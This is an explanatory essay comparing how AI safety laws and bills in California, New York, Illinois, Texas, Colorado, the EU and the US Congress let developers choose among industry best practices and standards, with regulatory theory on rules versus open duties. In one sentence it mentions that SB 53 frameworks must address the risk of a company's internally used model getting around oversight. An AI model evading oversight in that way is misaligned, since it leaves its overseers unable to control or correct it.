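# Flexible compliance clauses in AI law: letting developers choose among industry best practices and standards

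## What a flexible compliance clause is

A flexible compliance clause is a legal provision that lets a regulated firm choose its own safety measures based on industry best practices, published standards or official guidance. Several recent laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) contain one. A well-known example is in California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Legislators passed the bill in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Under its clause, a developer "shall consider industry best practices and applicable guidance" from the federal AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the US agency for measurement and technical guidance), California's Government Operations Agency and "other reputable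 standard-setting organizations".

The bill doesn't list any best practices, and it doesn't define "best practices" or "reputable". If NIST and a private standards body disagreed, the developer would have had to choose between them. The requirement to "consider" guidance is also weak, because a developer that read all the guidance, then wrote and filed a memo on why none of it suited its systems, would seem to have met it.

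The developer would have judged its own compliance first, followed by a hired auditor each year from 2026, and by a court only if the Attorney General sued. The California Legislature listed four considerations, "relevant but not conclusive", for the court to use in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. One was how the developer's safety protocol compared in quality with the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models. Competitors' practices could therefore have counted as evidence, but would not have been binding.

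### Four kinds of rule

Lawmakers have other ways to write a safety duty, and the differences are easiest to see on a single problem. Take the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. A thief who has the weights can get around the developer's protections and use the model for a fraction of what it cost to train, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, point out. A rule against this could take any of the following forms (the wordings are illustrations, not law):

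- A prescriptive rule: "Keep the weights on machines with no internet connection, and let nobody copy them without the approval of two named employees."
- A performance-based rule: "A team of professional attackers, with 90 days and $5 million, must fail to get the weights out."
- A management-based rule: "Work out how someone could steal the weights, write a plan that deals with each route, carry it out, and revise it every year."
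- A flexible compliance clause: "Take reasonable measures against theft of the weights and, in choosing them, consider industry best practices and the guidance of recognised standards bodies."

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, specify what the firm does, performance-based rules specify the results, and management-based rules govern its planning. Their main management-based example, from food safety, is close to a flexible compliance clause. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to find every point in production where they could control a hazard, set their own limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. Regulators publish non-binding guides with sample hazards and responses. A plant needs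 no advance approval, but inspectors can later find it in violation if its plan falls short or it ships contaminated food.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese later helped a National Academies committee develop a fuller scheme, which *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese 2019) presents as a grid. In the grid, a rule commands either means or ends, and it targets either one link in the chain of causes or the ultimate harm. The grid includes a type missing from the 2003 article, the general duty, such as a duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards. The drawbacks of a general duty are that penalties come only after something has gone wrong, and that a firm that does not know what to do gets little direction.

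A flexible compliance clause concerns where the content of a duty comes from, so a legislature can attach it to almost any kind of rule. For that reason, it has no cell of its own in this grid. Legislatures most often attach it to a general duty, where it partly makes up for the lack of direction because a firm unsure what reasonable care means can consult industry best practices and standards.

Real statutes mix these kinds of rules, and SB 1047 had all of them. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours (prescriptive), be able to shut a model down fully by any means they chose (performance-based), and write and follow a safety protocol (management-based). They would also have had to protect model weights with "reasonable" cybersecurity, appropriate to the risk, including the risk from sophisticated attackers. The duty to consider best practices would have applied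 to all of these requirements.

Writers use these labels inconsistently. Coglianese reports that people often say "performance-based" when they mean management-based, and Schuett and colleagues class both as "principle-based" regulation. A rule's label also doesn't determine how much freedom a firm has. If keeping the weights offline were the only way to survive the 90-day attack, the performance-based rule above would leave a developer no more choice than the prescriptive one.

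### Who writes the practices and standards

Some of the best practices and standards come from government agencies. NIST, for instance, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework and a companion profile for generative AI, which are voluntary unless a law gives them force. A statute that names an agency can become outdated. In June 2025, less than a year after SB 1047 passed, the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

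Formal standards bodies are mostly private organisations that publish agreed technical or management specifications. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Industry associations also write standards, as the American Petroleum Institute does for oil and gas. An unwritten practice that several leading companies share may also count as industry best practice.

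Consensus standards take a long time to make. At ISO, the relevant technical committee first votes on a proposal over three months. The proposal needs a simple majority and at least five members willing to supply experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee comments on successive versions until it reaches consensus. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, as reproduced by Metanorma, consensus requires "the resolution of substantial objections" but not unanimity. All national members vote on the resulting draft over three months, and on the final version over another two. To pass either vote, the draft needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. The AI Standards Hub describes broadly the same stages at other standards organisations, including Britain's BSI and the engineers' association IEEE.

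The three ISO ballots alone take eight months. An older ISO planning sheet gives a default of three years for the whole process and two years for an accelerated track. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) will replace its best model several times in that period, so a reference to "standards" does not by itself keep a law up to date. Company practices can change in a week, but the regulated firms control them entirely. Agency guidance can change in months, while an ISO standard takes years.

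### The ladder of legal force

Laws differ in how much force they give to the outside material. The table runs from the weakest link to the strongest.

| Rung | What the firm does with the practice or standard | What happens if it departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Consider | Takes it into account when choosing measures | Nothing, provided it did consider it |
| Describe | Publishes an account of how it uses it | Nothing, provided the account is true |
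| Follow or explain | Follows it, or gives reasons for not doing so | It has to defend its reasons |
| Presumption of conformity | May follow it; the law then treats the firm as compliant until someone shows the contrary | It has to show compliance some other way |
| Safe harbour | May follow it; the law then shields the firm from liability or penalty | It loses the shield |
| Mandatory incorporation | Must follow it | It breaks the law |

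SB 1047 contained the weakest form of flexible compliance clause, a duty to consider industry best practices. California's later statute, SB 53 of 2025, goes one step further. In the text that the legal database Counsel Stack publishes, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Read literally, this could perhaps let a developer comply by saying that it incorporates very little. But outsiders can read the description, and the developer must follow its own framework. A duty to consider would not by itself require a developer to publish such a description or follow a framework.

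The usual example of follow or explain is Britain's corporate governance code, under which listed companies either apply the code's provisions or tell shareholders why they have not. The presumption of conformity is found mainly in European product law, where, as Schuett and colleagues explain, it applies to standards from officially appointed bodies. California's SB 1047 would also have created a narrow presumption that a developer had properly told staff of their whistleblower rights if it posted a notice in every workplace or wrote to them once a year. Legislators could write that presumption because they knew exactly what adequate notice looks like, but they included none for the security of model weights.

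Texas's 2025 AI law includes a safe harbour, but lawyers summarise it differently. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile, or with another recognised framework, as a protection in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a much narrower protection, in which compliance with a framework matters only if a firm discovered its own violation, for example through a risk review.

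Some safe harbours are affirmative defences, which the firm has to prove. A legislature can also repeal them, as Colorado's did. The state's original AI Act let businesses that used AI for consequential decisions demonstrate reasonable care through a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The replacement, due to take effect in January 2027, drops both the duty of reasonable care and the affirmative defences (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*).

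A private standard has the most legal force when a government writes it into law, as many US states and cities do with the National Electrical Code. The voluntary standard then becomes binding. Firms can feel more pressure to follow a standard than its legal force implies. A cautious legal department, for example, may treat a safe harbour as compulsory even though the law doesn't require firms to use it.

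### The case for letting firms choose, and the case against

Supporters of flexible clauses start from what governments do not know. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the firm usually has the best information about its own risks and about ways to control them, so the measures it picks may cost less and work better than imposed ones. Managers and employees are also likelier to respect rules that their own organisation wrote, and firms that can experiment may find something better. Fixed rules, meanwhile, go out of date. Schuett and colleagues judged in 2024 that testing AI models for dangerous capabilities was "more art than science", that best practices for it did not yet exist, and that the companies held private knowledge about which techniques worked on their own models. A statute that fixed one test that year might soon have obliged developers to keep running an obsolete one. (The same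 judgement is awkward for a clause that tells developers to consider best practices, since for this task there were none.)

Opponents argue that firms tend to underinvest in safety when other people bear part of the harm, which is why governments regulate them. A developer with a free choice will be tempted by the cheapest measure that a respectable competitor also uses, and if the few large developers all choose it, that measure becomes industry best practice. California's legislators conceded in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says federal agencies should be able to run formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results, including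 minimum safety measures. The group is happy for those standards to draw on industry best practices, but it doesn't want companies to select the standards or be free to decline them.

Specific rules don't fix bad incentives, because firms can game them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions tests. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers apply them, and adding more specific rules as knowledge grows. A legislature that adopts the principles without the oversight is not following this recommendation. The recommendation explicitly assumes that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

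The balance also differs between safety measures. In 2024, the argument that government knew too little to set specific rules looked strong for capability testing. It is weaker for protecting model weights from theft, because national security agencies know much about hostile states' methods that many companies don't. Schuett and colleagues therefore think regulators and standards bodies could write fairly specific security requirements.

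It is hard to settle the dispute by counting disasters, because disasters are rare. A committee that included Coglianese studied pipelines and offshore drilling in North America and the North Sea, and found little systematic evidence on whether one rule design works better than another. The available evidence is fragmentary. The text of a law shows what a firm has to do on paper, and theory shows what a self-interested firm would then do, if the assumptions about its costs and the regulator's knowledge hold. Court records show how judges and agencies interpret a vague word, but only in disputes that someone chose to bring. Researchers can use statistics to compare many firms at once, but this works far better for common injuries and violations than for catastrophes. Investigators can trace a single accident to a particular choice or rule, but nobody holds an inquiry at a plant where the choice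 turned out well. Reviewers of a new AI law can check what developers published in its first year, but it takes much longer to tell whether their models became safer.

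## How AI laws word the clause

In March 2024, California's legislators wrote a clause that would have made outside guidance binding on developers. By the end of August, when SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, the clause only required developers to "consider" that guidance. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted wording under which developers describe their own approach to standards. Lawmakers in Texas and the European Union instead offer firms a legal advantage for following a standard.

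### SB 1047: from "implement" to "consider"

The March draft turned on a defined term, "covered guidance". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, lists its three parts:

- guidance from NIST and from the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created;
- industry best practices, including the precautions and tests of developers with comparable models, and practices that experts in academia or the nonprofit sector generally recognised;
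- safety standards from standard-setting organisations.

Before training a model, a developer had to incorporate all covered guidance in deciding whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer had to certify the result to the new office under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't make the determination, it had to "implement all covered guidance", along with cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol.

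This is mandatory incorporation, the top rung of the ladder, and it applied to far more than published standards. If one company had started keeping its weights on machines with no internet connection, every company with a comparable model would arguably have had to do the same, whether or not the precaution worked. The drafters seem to have recognized that developers would struggle to adopt precautions they didn't know about, because they told the Frontier Model Division to run confidential forums where developers could share their practices without breaking antitrust law.

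Nobody had listed the guidance, so a company officer would have sworn to incorporating "all" of a body of material with no clear limits. If two pieces of guidance conflicted, a developer required to incorporate "all" of them would have had no basis for choosing between them. Professors and private standards bodies could also have changed a developer's legal duties without a vote by legislators.

The committee named the trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as opponents of the bill. The AI developer Anthropic objected more generally to a later draft, arguing in a July 2024 letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state might be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes. The bill's text doesn't show which of these objections persuaded legislators.

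In the final version, the California Legislature dropped the defined term, the duty to implement, and the reference to what academic and nonprofit experts recognise. It kept "industry best practices" without explaining the phrase. It replaced the sworn certificate with an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers also had to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes in industry best practices, but had to modify them only "if necessary".

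The duty to consider was weak, but a developer also had a much stronger duty to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The March draft would have made competitors' practices compulsory. In this version, a court could instead treat them as evidence, asking whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of its competitors.

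Suppose three companies have equally powerful models, and two of them pay biologists to spend eight weeks testing whether the model helps with bioweapons. The third reads about these tests, decides they cost too much and skips them. It has met its duty to consider industry best practice. But if someone then used its model in an attack, the Attorney General could show the court the other two companies' protocols and argue that the third company's was inferior. The company could still defend itself, because the comparison would not be conclusive.

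If all three had skipped the tests, the comparison would not have counted against any of them. A court could still have found fault, since it could also weigh the quality of the protocol and the rigour of the developer's work on risk, but the Attorney General would have lost the easiest argument.

The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that is $20 million and then $60 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had not consulted any NIST documents but had caused no such harm or threat, the realistic risk was an injunction.

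### SB 53: describing an approach

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, contains no duty of reasonable care. Legislators wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made publishing frontier AI frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The bill therefore requires large frontier developers to publish a framework but lets them decide most of its content. Large frontier developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

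A framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights, and handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The first topic, set out in the flexible compliance clause quoted earlier, is how the developer "approaches" incorporating standards and best practices. The act doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or name NIST, ISO or any other body.

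A developer that adopts no standard at all could probably satisfy this clause by publishing something like the following (the wording is invented):

"We have reviewed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the relevant ISO standards. In our judgement, none of them deals with catastrophic risk in enough detail to improve on our own methods, so we have incorporated none of them. We repeat this review every year."

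A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it implements its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could not, for example, write that it follows NIST's framework if nobody there had done so. A cautious lawyer might also cut the last sentence of the company's statement, because it is the only one that promises future action.

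The permissive reading looks stronger. Elsewhere in the same section, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices, so the legislature plainly knew how to distinguish encouragement from a duty, and it didn't write a duty to adopt any standards. Against this reading, the Attorney General could argue that a company can't describe how it approaches incorporating standards if it incorporates none, and could cite the legislature's direction that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

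The binding part of SB 53 is the developer's duty to comply with its own framework. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. A company that promises to run every test in a named standard before each release breaks the law if it skips one, while a company that promises to "draw on relevant standards where appropriate" can hardly break its promise. Companies may still have other reasons to be precise, such as the trust of customers or staff.

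A developer can also withdraw a commitment. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change or accept the justification. A company that finds a standard too expensive can therefore lawfully stop following it, as long as it changes the framework first and publishes its reasons.

### When a federal rule can replace a state one

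SB 53 treats incident reporting differently. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare to the office that it will follow the federal requirements instead. From then on, it counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones, and it breaks California law if it fails to meet them.

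Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding in California on a developer that chose it. This is much stronger than the clause on best practices. The difference makes sense because an official can compare two reporting rules by their deadlines, their definitions of an incident and the information they require, but would find it much harder to judge whether two methods of testing for dangerous capabilities are equivalent.

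In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with national policy. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether letting developers follow federal rules instead will protect the state laws from a challenge.

### New York: "in detail"

New York's law was originally closer to SB 1047. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also required an annual review of each developer's safety protocol to account for changes in the developer's models and in industry practice.

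Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the agreed text scaled back developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry and closely tracks parts of SB 53. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California, New York moved from a duty to have adequate safeguards to a duty to publish a framework and keep to it.

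The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* words the clause much as California's SB 53 does, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles", rather than "approaches", the incorporation of standards and best practices. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, suspects that the change of verb makes little practical difference, though "handles" may hint that the state expects more than a high-level description. The words "in detail" probably matter more. The three-sentence statement above would be riskier in New York, where the Attorney General could object that it doesn't detail which standards the company reviewed or why it rejected them. A developer could meet that objection by writing three pages instead, still without adopting any standards or best practices.

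A larger difference from California is that New York's act sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Large developers pay for the office in proportion to their share. Pozza and colleagues note that the office can make rules. It might use them to spell out how much detail is enough, though it is harder to see how it could order a developer to adopt a particular standard under a clause that only requires a description. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in that state's act.

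Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. They can follow a designated federal rule instead, as in California, but they must send New York copies of their federal reports.

### Illinois: an outside auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses California's wording on standards almost exactly, including the verb "approaches". The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in January 2028.

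The main addition is an annual audit, which no other US jurisdiction requires, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). A large developer must hire a third party with experience in frontier model safety to carry it out. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

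The auditor examines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks. This includes whether the framework describes the developer's approach to standards and whether the developer did what it promised in the framework, but not whether it chose good standards. A company that followed a weak framework perfectly would therefore pass.

The audit does make promises easier to check. In California, the Attorney General depends largely on whistleblowers, incident reports and the company's own publications to learn that a developer has broken its framework, whereas in Illinois an auditor with access to internal documents checks compliance every year. But vague promises are still hard to break, so better detection gives a company that mainly wants to avoid penalties more reason to make them. Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's, and failing to arrange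 an audit is also a violation.

A flexible compliance clause also applies to the auditors, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have developed theirs over generations, but auditors of frontier AI frameworks will have to work out much of what is generally accepted as they go.

Illinois goes furthest in deferring to federal rules. It lets a federal rule replace compliance with its entire act, while California and New York let one replace only their incident-reporting duties. To qualify in Illinois, the federal rule must have substantially equivalent requirements for incident reporting and independent audits, and must aim to reduce catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. The Illinois agency "shall" designate qualifying federal rules, whereas the other two states' offices "may" do so. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big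 oversight* points out that, because failing the federal standard violates Illinois law, the state's Attorney General might enforce federal requirements that the federal government itself chose not to enforce.

### Texas and Colorado: a defence for following a framework

Unlike the three laws discussed above, Texas's law gives developers legal protection for choosing a respected standard, although the protection is narrower than it first appears.

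The Texas law, in force since January 2026, mostly prohibits intentional misuse of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through outside feedback, adversarial testing or following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. This supports the narrower of the two lawyers' readings described earlier.

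Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties are up to $200,000 for each violation the company can't fix. Following NIST's profile therefore helps protect companies that already look for their own mistakes, but a company that never looks has little reason to adopt the framework.

Colorado's original act used standards more broadly. A business could show reasonable care by running a NIST-style risk programme, and it had a defence if it found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or an equivalent. Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect, so no business ever relied on the defence. Dunne credits the December 2025 executive order with rolling back or narrowing laws in several states, including Colorado.

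### The European Union: follow the code or prove an alternative

The EU's AI Act of 2024 links standards to duties that apply with or without them. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Publishing a description is not enough to comply. The act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

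There are three ways to show compliance. The strongest is to follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 gives firms that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, so if a standard covers cybersecurity but not model evaluation, the firm still has to show that its evaluations are adequate.

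Standards take years to write, so Articles 53 and 55 of the act let a provider rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Article 56 requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and help with the drafting of these codes, and developers, academics and civil society groups can take part. The Commission published the code for general-purpose models in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary.

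A provider that uses neither route must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. This is the sharpest contrast with SB 53. Both laws let a developer reject every published standard and use its own methods. Under SB 53, the developer meets its duties by explaining its approach and following its own framework, and no regulator judges its choice of methods. In Europe, it has to persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate.

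Article 56 also gave the EU a fallback, allowing the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. So developers who disliked the drafts had to consider what the Commission might write instead. California's developers face no such prospect under SB 53.

The fines are also much larger. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

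Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The act's other main use of harmonised standards is for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission proposed delaying the duties for these systems, partly because the standards were late. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

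An Illinois bill, separate from the act that became law, would draw on EU rules. It would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant with one of the bill's central duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act.

### The texts side by side

The table leaves out Colorado, whose defences are gone.

| Law | Verb | Sources named | Legal effect | Who judges | Maximum penalty |
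|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | "Implement" | NIST, a new state office, comparable developers, experts, standards bodies | Binding on a developer that cannot rule out hazardous capabilities | State office reviews; Attorney General sues | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, then 30% |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | "Consider" | Industry, AI Safety Institute, NIST, a state agency, "reputable" bodies | Weak duty beside a strong duty of reasonable care | Auditor; court if the Attorney General sues | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat |
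| SB 53, California | Describe how it "approaches" | None by name | Developer must keep to what it wrote | Court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" | None by name | As in California | New state office oversees; court if the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act | Describe how it "approaches" | None by name | As in California, with an annual audit from 2028 | Auditor; court if the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million |
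| Texas act | "Substantially complies" | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | Defence if an internal review finds the violation | Court, if the Attorney General sues | $200,000 per incurable violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "May rely on" | Code of practice, harmonised standards | Code helps show compliance; a standard creates a presumption; others must prove an alternative | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

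### The federal bill

A bill in Congress would combine the state model with something closer to the European one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the duties in the bill, H.R. 9925, grow with the size of the developer.

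The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) similarly requires a large developer's framework to include information on how the developer "carries out" the incorporation of "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". This verb is slightly firmer than California's because it implies that the developer does incorporate some of them. The list omits the word "standards", as does the bill's clause on auditors, although Illinois includes it in its own auditor clause.

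The bill also adds a power that the California and Illinois acts lack. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks on every listed topic, and review them at least once a year. Depending on their content, these regulations could create a state-set baseline, meaning a minimum safety requirement that the government fixes and a developer may exceed but not replace. The bill's text seems to let the Under Secretary either require every framework to include a particular kind of test for bioweapons risk or merely require a chapter on testing.

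Large developers would also need an annual audit of whether they had complied with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. An "independent verification organisation", a private body with a federal licence, would further assess any developer that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These verifiers would judge whether the developer's framework and practices were adequate, which Illinois auditors don't do. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

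There is no agreed way to do that calculation, and the bill doesn't provide one. An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. The bill thus gives verifiers much of the freedom that state laws give to developers, but it also gives them a reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to fall short. The exception is if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier would also lose its licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete.

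Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the broad Great American AI Act released in June 2026, went further and would have required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended private verifiers as more agile than a federal regulator. Dunne considers that draft more demanding than the EU's rules for high-risk systems, under which a manufacturer may declare that its own product conforms. He adds that general-purpose AI doesn't fit the EU's product-safety model well.

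The June draft would also have restricted state AI laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). What states would lose under such a preemption clause depends on how demanding the federal regulations were. Demanding regulations would take away some of the freedom developers now have under SB 53. If the regulations were weak, the country would have one flexible compliance clause instead of three, and states would have less room to try something stricter. Neither outcome is close, since *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026.

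## What theory predicts about fixed rules and free choice

The texts of the state laws and the federal bill can't show which of them would lead to safer AI models. Economists and legal scholars were comparing fixed rules with free choice long before AI laws existed. Their predictions depend on facts that a legislature can at least estimate, such as how often a rule will apply, how quickly it will go out of date, how much the regulated firms differ, and what share of any damage they would have to pay for.

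### When a detailed rule pays for itself

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes laws by when their specific requirements are decided. The requirements of a rule, such as "test the model for eight weeks", are decided before anyone acts. With what Kaplow calls a standard, such as "test the model adequately", a court or agency decides what the law requires when applying it to something a firm has already done. These standards are open-ended legal duties, not technical specifications like ISO's, so "open duty" is a less confusing name for them.

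A rule costs more to write than an open duty, because officials have to do the research in advance, including on situations that may never arise. But an open duty costs more to apply, because each firm has to work out what a court will expect, or pay lawyers to predict it, and the court has to work it out again if there is a dispute. Those costs recur every time, while officials pay for a rule once, however many firms use it. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often the same situation comes up.

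As an invented example, suppose a detailed rule on testing models for help with bioweapons takes 3,000 staff hours to write and saves developers and officials 200 hours at each model release. If officials rewrite the rule from scratch once a year, it breaks even at 15 releases a year. If testing methods change so fast that officials have to rewrite it twice a year, the work takes 6,000 hours and the rule breaks even at 30 releases. Five developers with four releases each would make 20 releases a year, enough to justify writing the rule once a year but not twice.

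By this reasoning, frontier AI is poorly suited to detailed rules because it has few developers and its methods change quickly. A detailed rule makes much more sense for how chatbots must identify themselves, since thousands of businesses could apply it for years.

But for catastrophic risks, choosing the right precaution matters far more than the cost of drafting the rule. At $150 an hour, writing the rule twice a year would cost $900,000. If the rule led to a better test that cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction in risk would be worth $1 million a year.

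Rules can be detailed, although people often object that they are crude. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Officials can write a rule with twenty exceptions if they are willing to pay for the research, and a court can apply an open duty crudely. A fair comparison is therefore between a detailed rule and an equally detailed reading of the open duty.

A flexible compliance clause falls between a fixed rule and an open duty. NIST or ISO has already done the research, and the legislature borrows the result. The developer still has to decide which parts suit its model, and Kaplow assumes that someone may eventually check that decision. A court could have done so under SB 1047, but under SB 53 nobody judges whether a developer's measures were adequate. California therefore avoids much of the cost of an open duty by omitting the step that would determine what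 the duty requires.

Kaplow also assumes that everyone knows what precautions cost. If only the developer knows, it can overstate the cost of a precaution, hoping a court will find the precaution unreasonable. A fixed rule leaves less room for this once it is in force, although developers can still exaggerate while officials are drafting it.

### Where firms differ and results are hard to measure

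Coglianese and Lazer start from what officials would need to know to write each kind of rule. For a performance-based rule, they must be able to measure results, or something that closely tracks results. A prescriptive rule works best if firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, because then one measure can suit them all. This gives four combinations:

| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
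|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Prescriptive or performance-based rule | Performance-based rule |
| Results are hard to measure | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

Food plants and chemical works belong in the bottom right corner. A laboratory can find bacteria in meat, but the meat may have to leave the plant before the results arrive. Serious chemical accidents are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence that a plant is safe. The US rule on chemical process safety covers more than 25,000 sites, from oil companies to public wastewater plants, and no single list of equipment would suit them all.

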